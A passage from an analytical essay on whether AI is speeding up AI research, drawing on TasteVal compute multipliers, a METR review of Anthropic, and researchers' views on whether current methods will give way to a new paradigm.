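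In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something closer to research skill. They gave AI models eight research problems of the kind AI companies work on. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

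The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

| Proxy for effort | Doubling time | Time left if m is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| Revenue, 2026, annualised | 4 months | 13 months |
| Work at Anthropic, from Claude's share | 14 months | 3.9 years |
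| Compute multiplier in TasteVal | 3 months | 10 months |

The bottom row is the least safe to use. The multiplier measures how efficiently a model chooses experiments, but an AI company also needs chips, data and time for long training runs. Once a model has matched the expert, the multiplier depends only on how quickly it did so, and better results no longer raise it.

When computing use is ignored, however, the models' final scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Each doubling of the score therefore came with roughly one doubling of the multiplier before December 2025 and almost five since then. This may reflect falling returns, with much more efficient research producing results that improve no faster than before. But the interval for the score's doubling time runs from 8.4 to 29.8 months, so an acceleration could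 have gone undetected.

Progress at one company seems to have accelerated. Researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the estimate was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

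If the estimate of a twofold speedup is right and the ceiling has not moved, every forecast of how many years Anthropic's methods will last should be halved. An approach that would have lasted another ten years at the old pace would last five more.

### Would AI also find a successor sooner?

Using up an approach faster shortens its life only if something better is available. Otherwise progress slows down. AI could also help find alternatives sooner by adding to the research effort. If AI multiplied that effort by five, and new approaches arrived five times as often, the 13 per cent chance of a new approach within five years would become 51 per cent.

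AI has shown little sign yet of inventing new approaches to AI. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 AI submissions by originality. Some followed existing recipes, others combined or modified known methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. But none of the human submissions did either, so the test cannot show that people are better at inventing new approaches. The test also allowed only forty hours on one chip, which is not much time to invent anything.

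Tests of AI's research judgment give mixed results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with published papers by human researchers in the same areas. The AI agents fell well short, more because of their concrete approaches than the directions they chose. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the reverse in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

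*IdeaTaste* is also a flawed test for this purpose because it scores proposals partly by how well they match what human researchers went on to do. A system would lose points for an idea that nobody else had. In 1988 a proposal to drop grammar rules and translate by statistics might have scored badly.

AI can do original work in mathematics, where it solved several famous open problems in 2026. A computer can check a proof, and an AI company can also check a new training method by trying it. But a small trial may be misleading, as it was for neural translation when there was little text to learn from. An automated search that ranks ideas by small experiments could therefore discard the successor to the present approach, and a search at full scale would cost far more.

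### Researchers who think AI needs a new approach

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Most respondents were academics. The question did not specify whether current approaches included reasoning training, which was then only months old. Those who answered "unlikely" may also have disagreed about what was missing.

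Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 for a new paradigm because language models learn to imitate what people write and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. Reasoning training has since moved some way towards what he wanted, because it rewards results. If companies continue in that direction, the new paradigm could arrive gradually, and historians would find it as hard to date as extreme ultraviolet lithography.

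Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", has argued that language models cannot work reliably for long because their errors accumulate. If each word has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n words contains no errors is

(1 − e)^n

At one error per 1,000 words, a model has a 37 per cent chance of writing 1,000 words without an error and about a 0.005 per cent chance of writing 10,000. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a model cannot notice and fix a mistake. By November 2026 models were completing software tasks that take a person a week, which is strong evidence against that assumption. This evidence does not affect LeCun's other main argument, that text teaches a model too little about the physical world, because hardly any of those tasks involve physical objects.

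Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. His reason was that models generalise much worse than people, who can learn a skill from far fewer examples. He expected present methods to keep improving for a while and then peter out. He did not say when the improvement would end, so almost any pace of progress, including the rapid progress of 2026, is compatible with his forecast.

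Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the successor to the present approach to resemble the learning algorithms of the human brain. In essays published in 2025, Byrnes pointed out that people have built whole sciences without anyone to teach them, and argued that language models depend on what people already know. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken that argument, though solving a problem that others have posed is a smaller achievement than founding a field.

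Byrnes also thinks a brain-like method might need little computing power and could come from a small group. In that case, no one could see it coming from the proxies for effort at large companies.

### Companies that expect present methods to carry on

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, described three possible futures. In one, The Decoder reports, progress stalls because the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, or because energy and chips run short. Anthropic considered this unlikely because it saw no flattening.

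That is a weak reason by itself, since early data from an S-curve would look the same. Anthropic's evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is a better reason, because this speed-up could keep progress going. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of what to do next compared well with the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and 64 per cent by April 2026.

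When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a well-known forecast, the chance that better research judgment alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation and warned that models had so far improved mainly at tuning and adapting known methods. If further progress needs new ideas, the trend may slow.

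The companies might also choose to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this on 12 September 2026, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If the companies kept that promise, the curve of pretraining loss over time would flatten, and a forecaster unaware of the agreement could easily mistake this for a ceiling, much as one could have misread the first plateau at Control Data.

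### Institutions that set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with AI companies mostly about the consequences, arguing that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), comparing AI with electricity and the internet.

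This claim is about adoption, so it could be right whether deep learning has three years left or forty. But if hospitals and governments take decades to reorganise around a technology, they may still be installing deep learning long after researchers have moved on, just as companies kept installing expert systems.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. If they are right, AI will speed up the refinement of present methods, where many results can be scored, much more than the search for new ones.

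There is good evidence for a gap, but less evidence that it is growing. For four of their problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Claude Opus 4.5 kept 40 per cent of its usual compute multiplier, and the newer Opus 5.0 kept 49 per cent. The difference means little with only four problems, and all four were still much better defined than writing a paper from scratch.

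The Decoder reports that human review of code had become the new bottleneck at the AI company Anthropic by June. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop development there from accelerating further over the next year.
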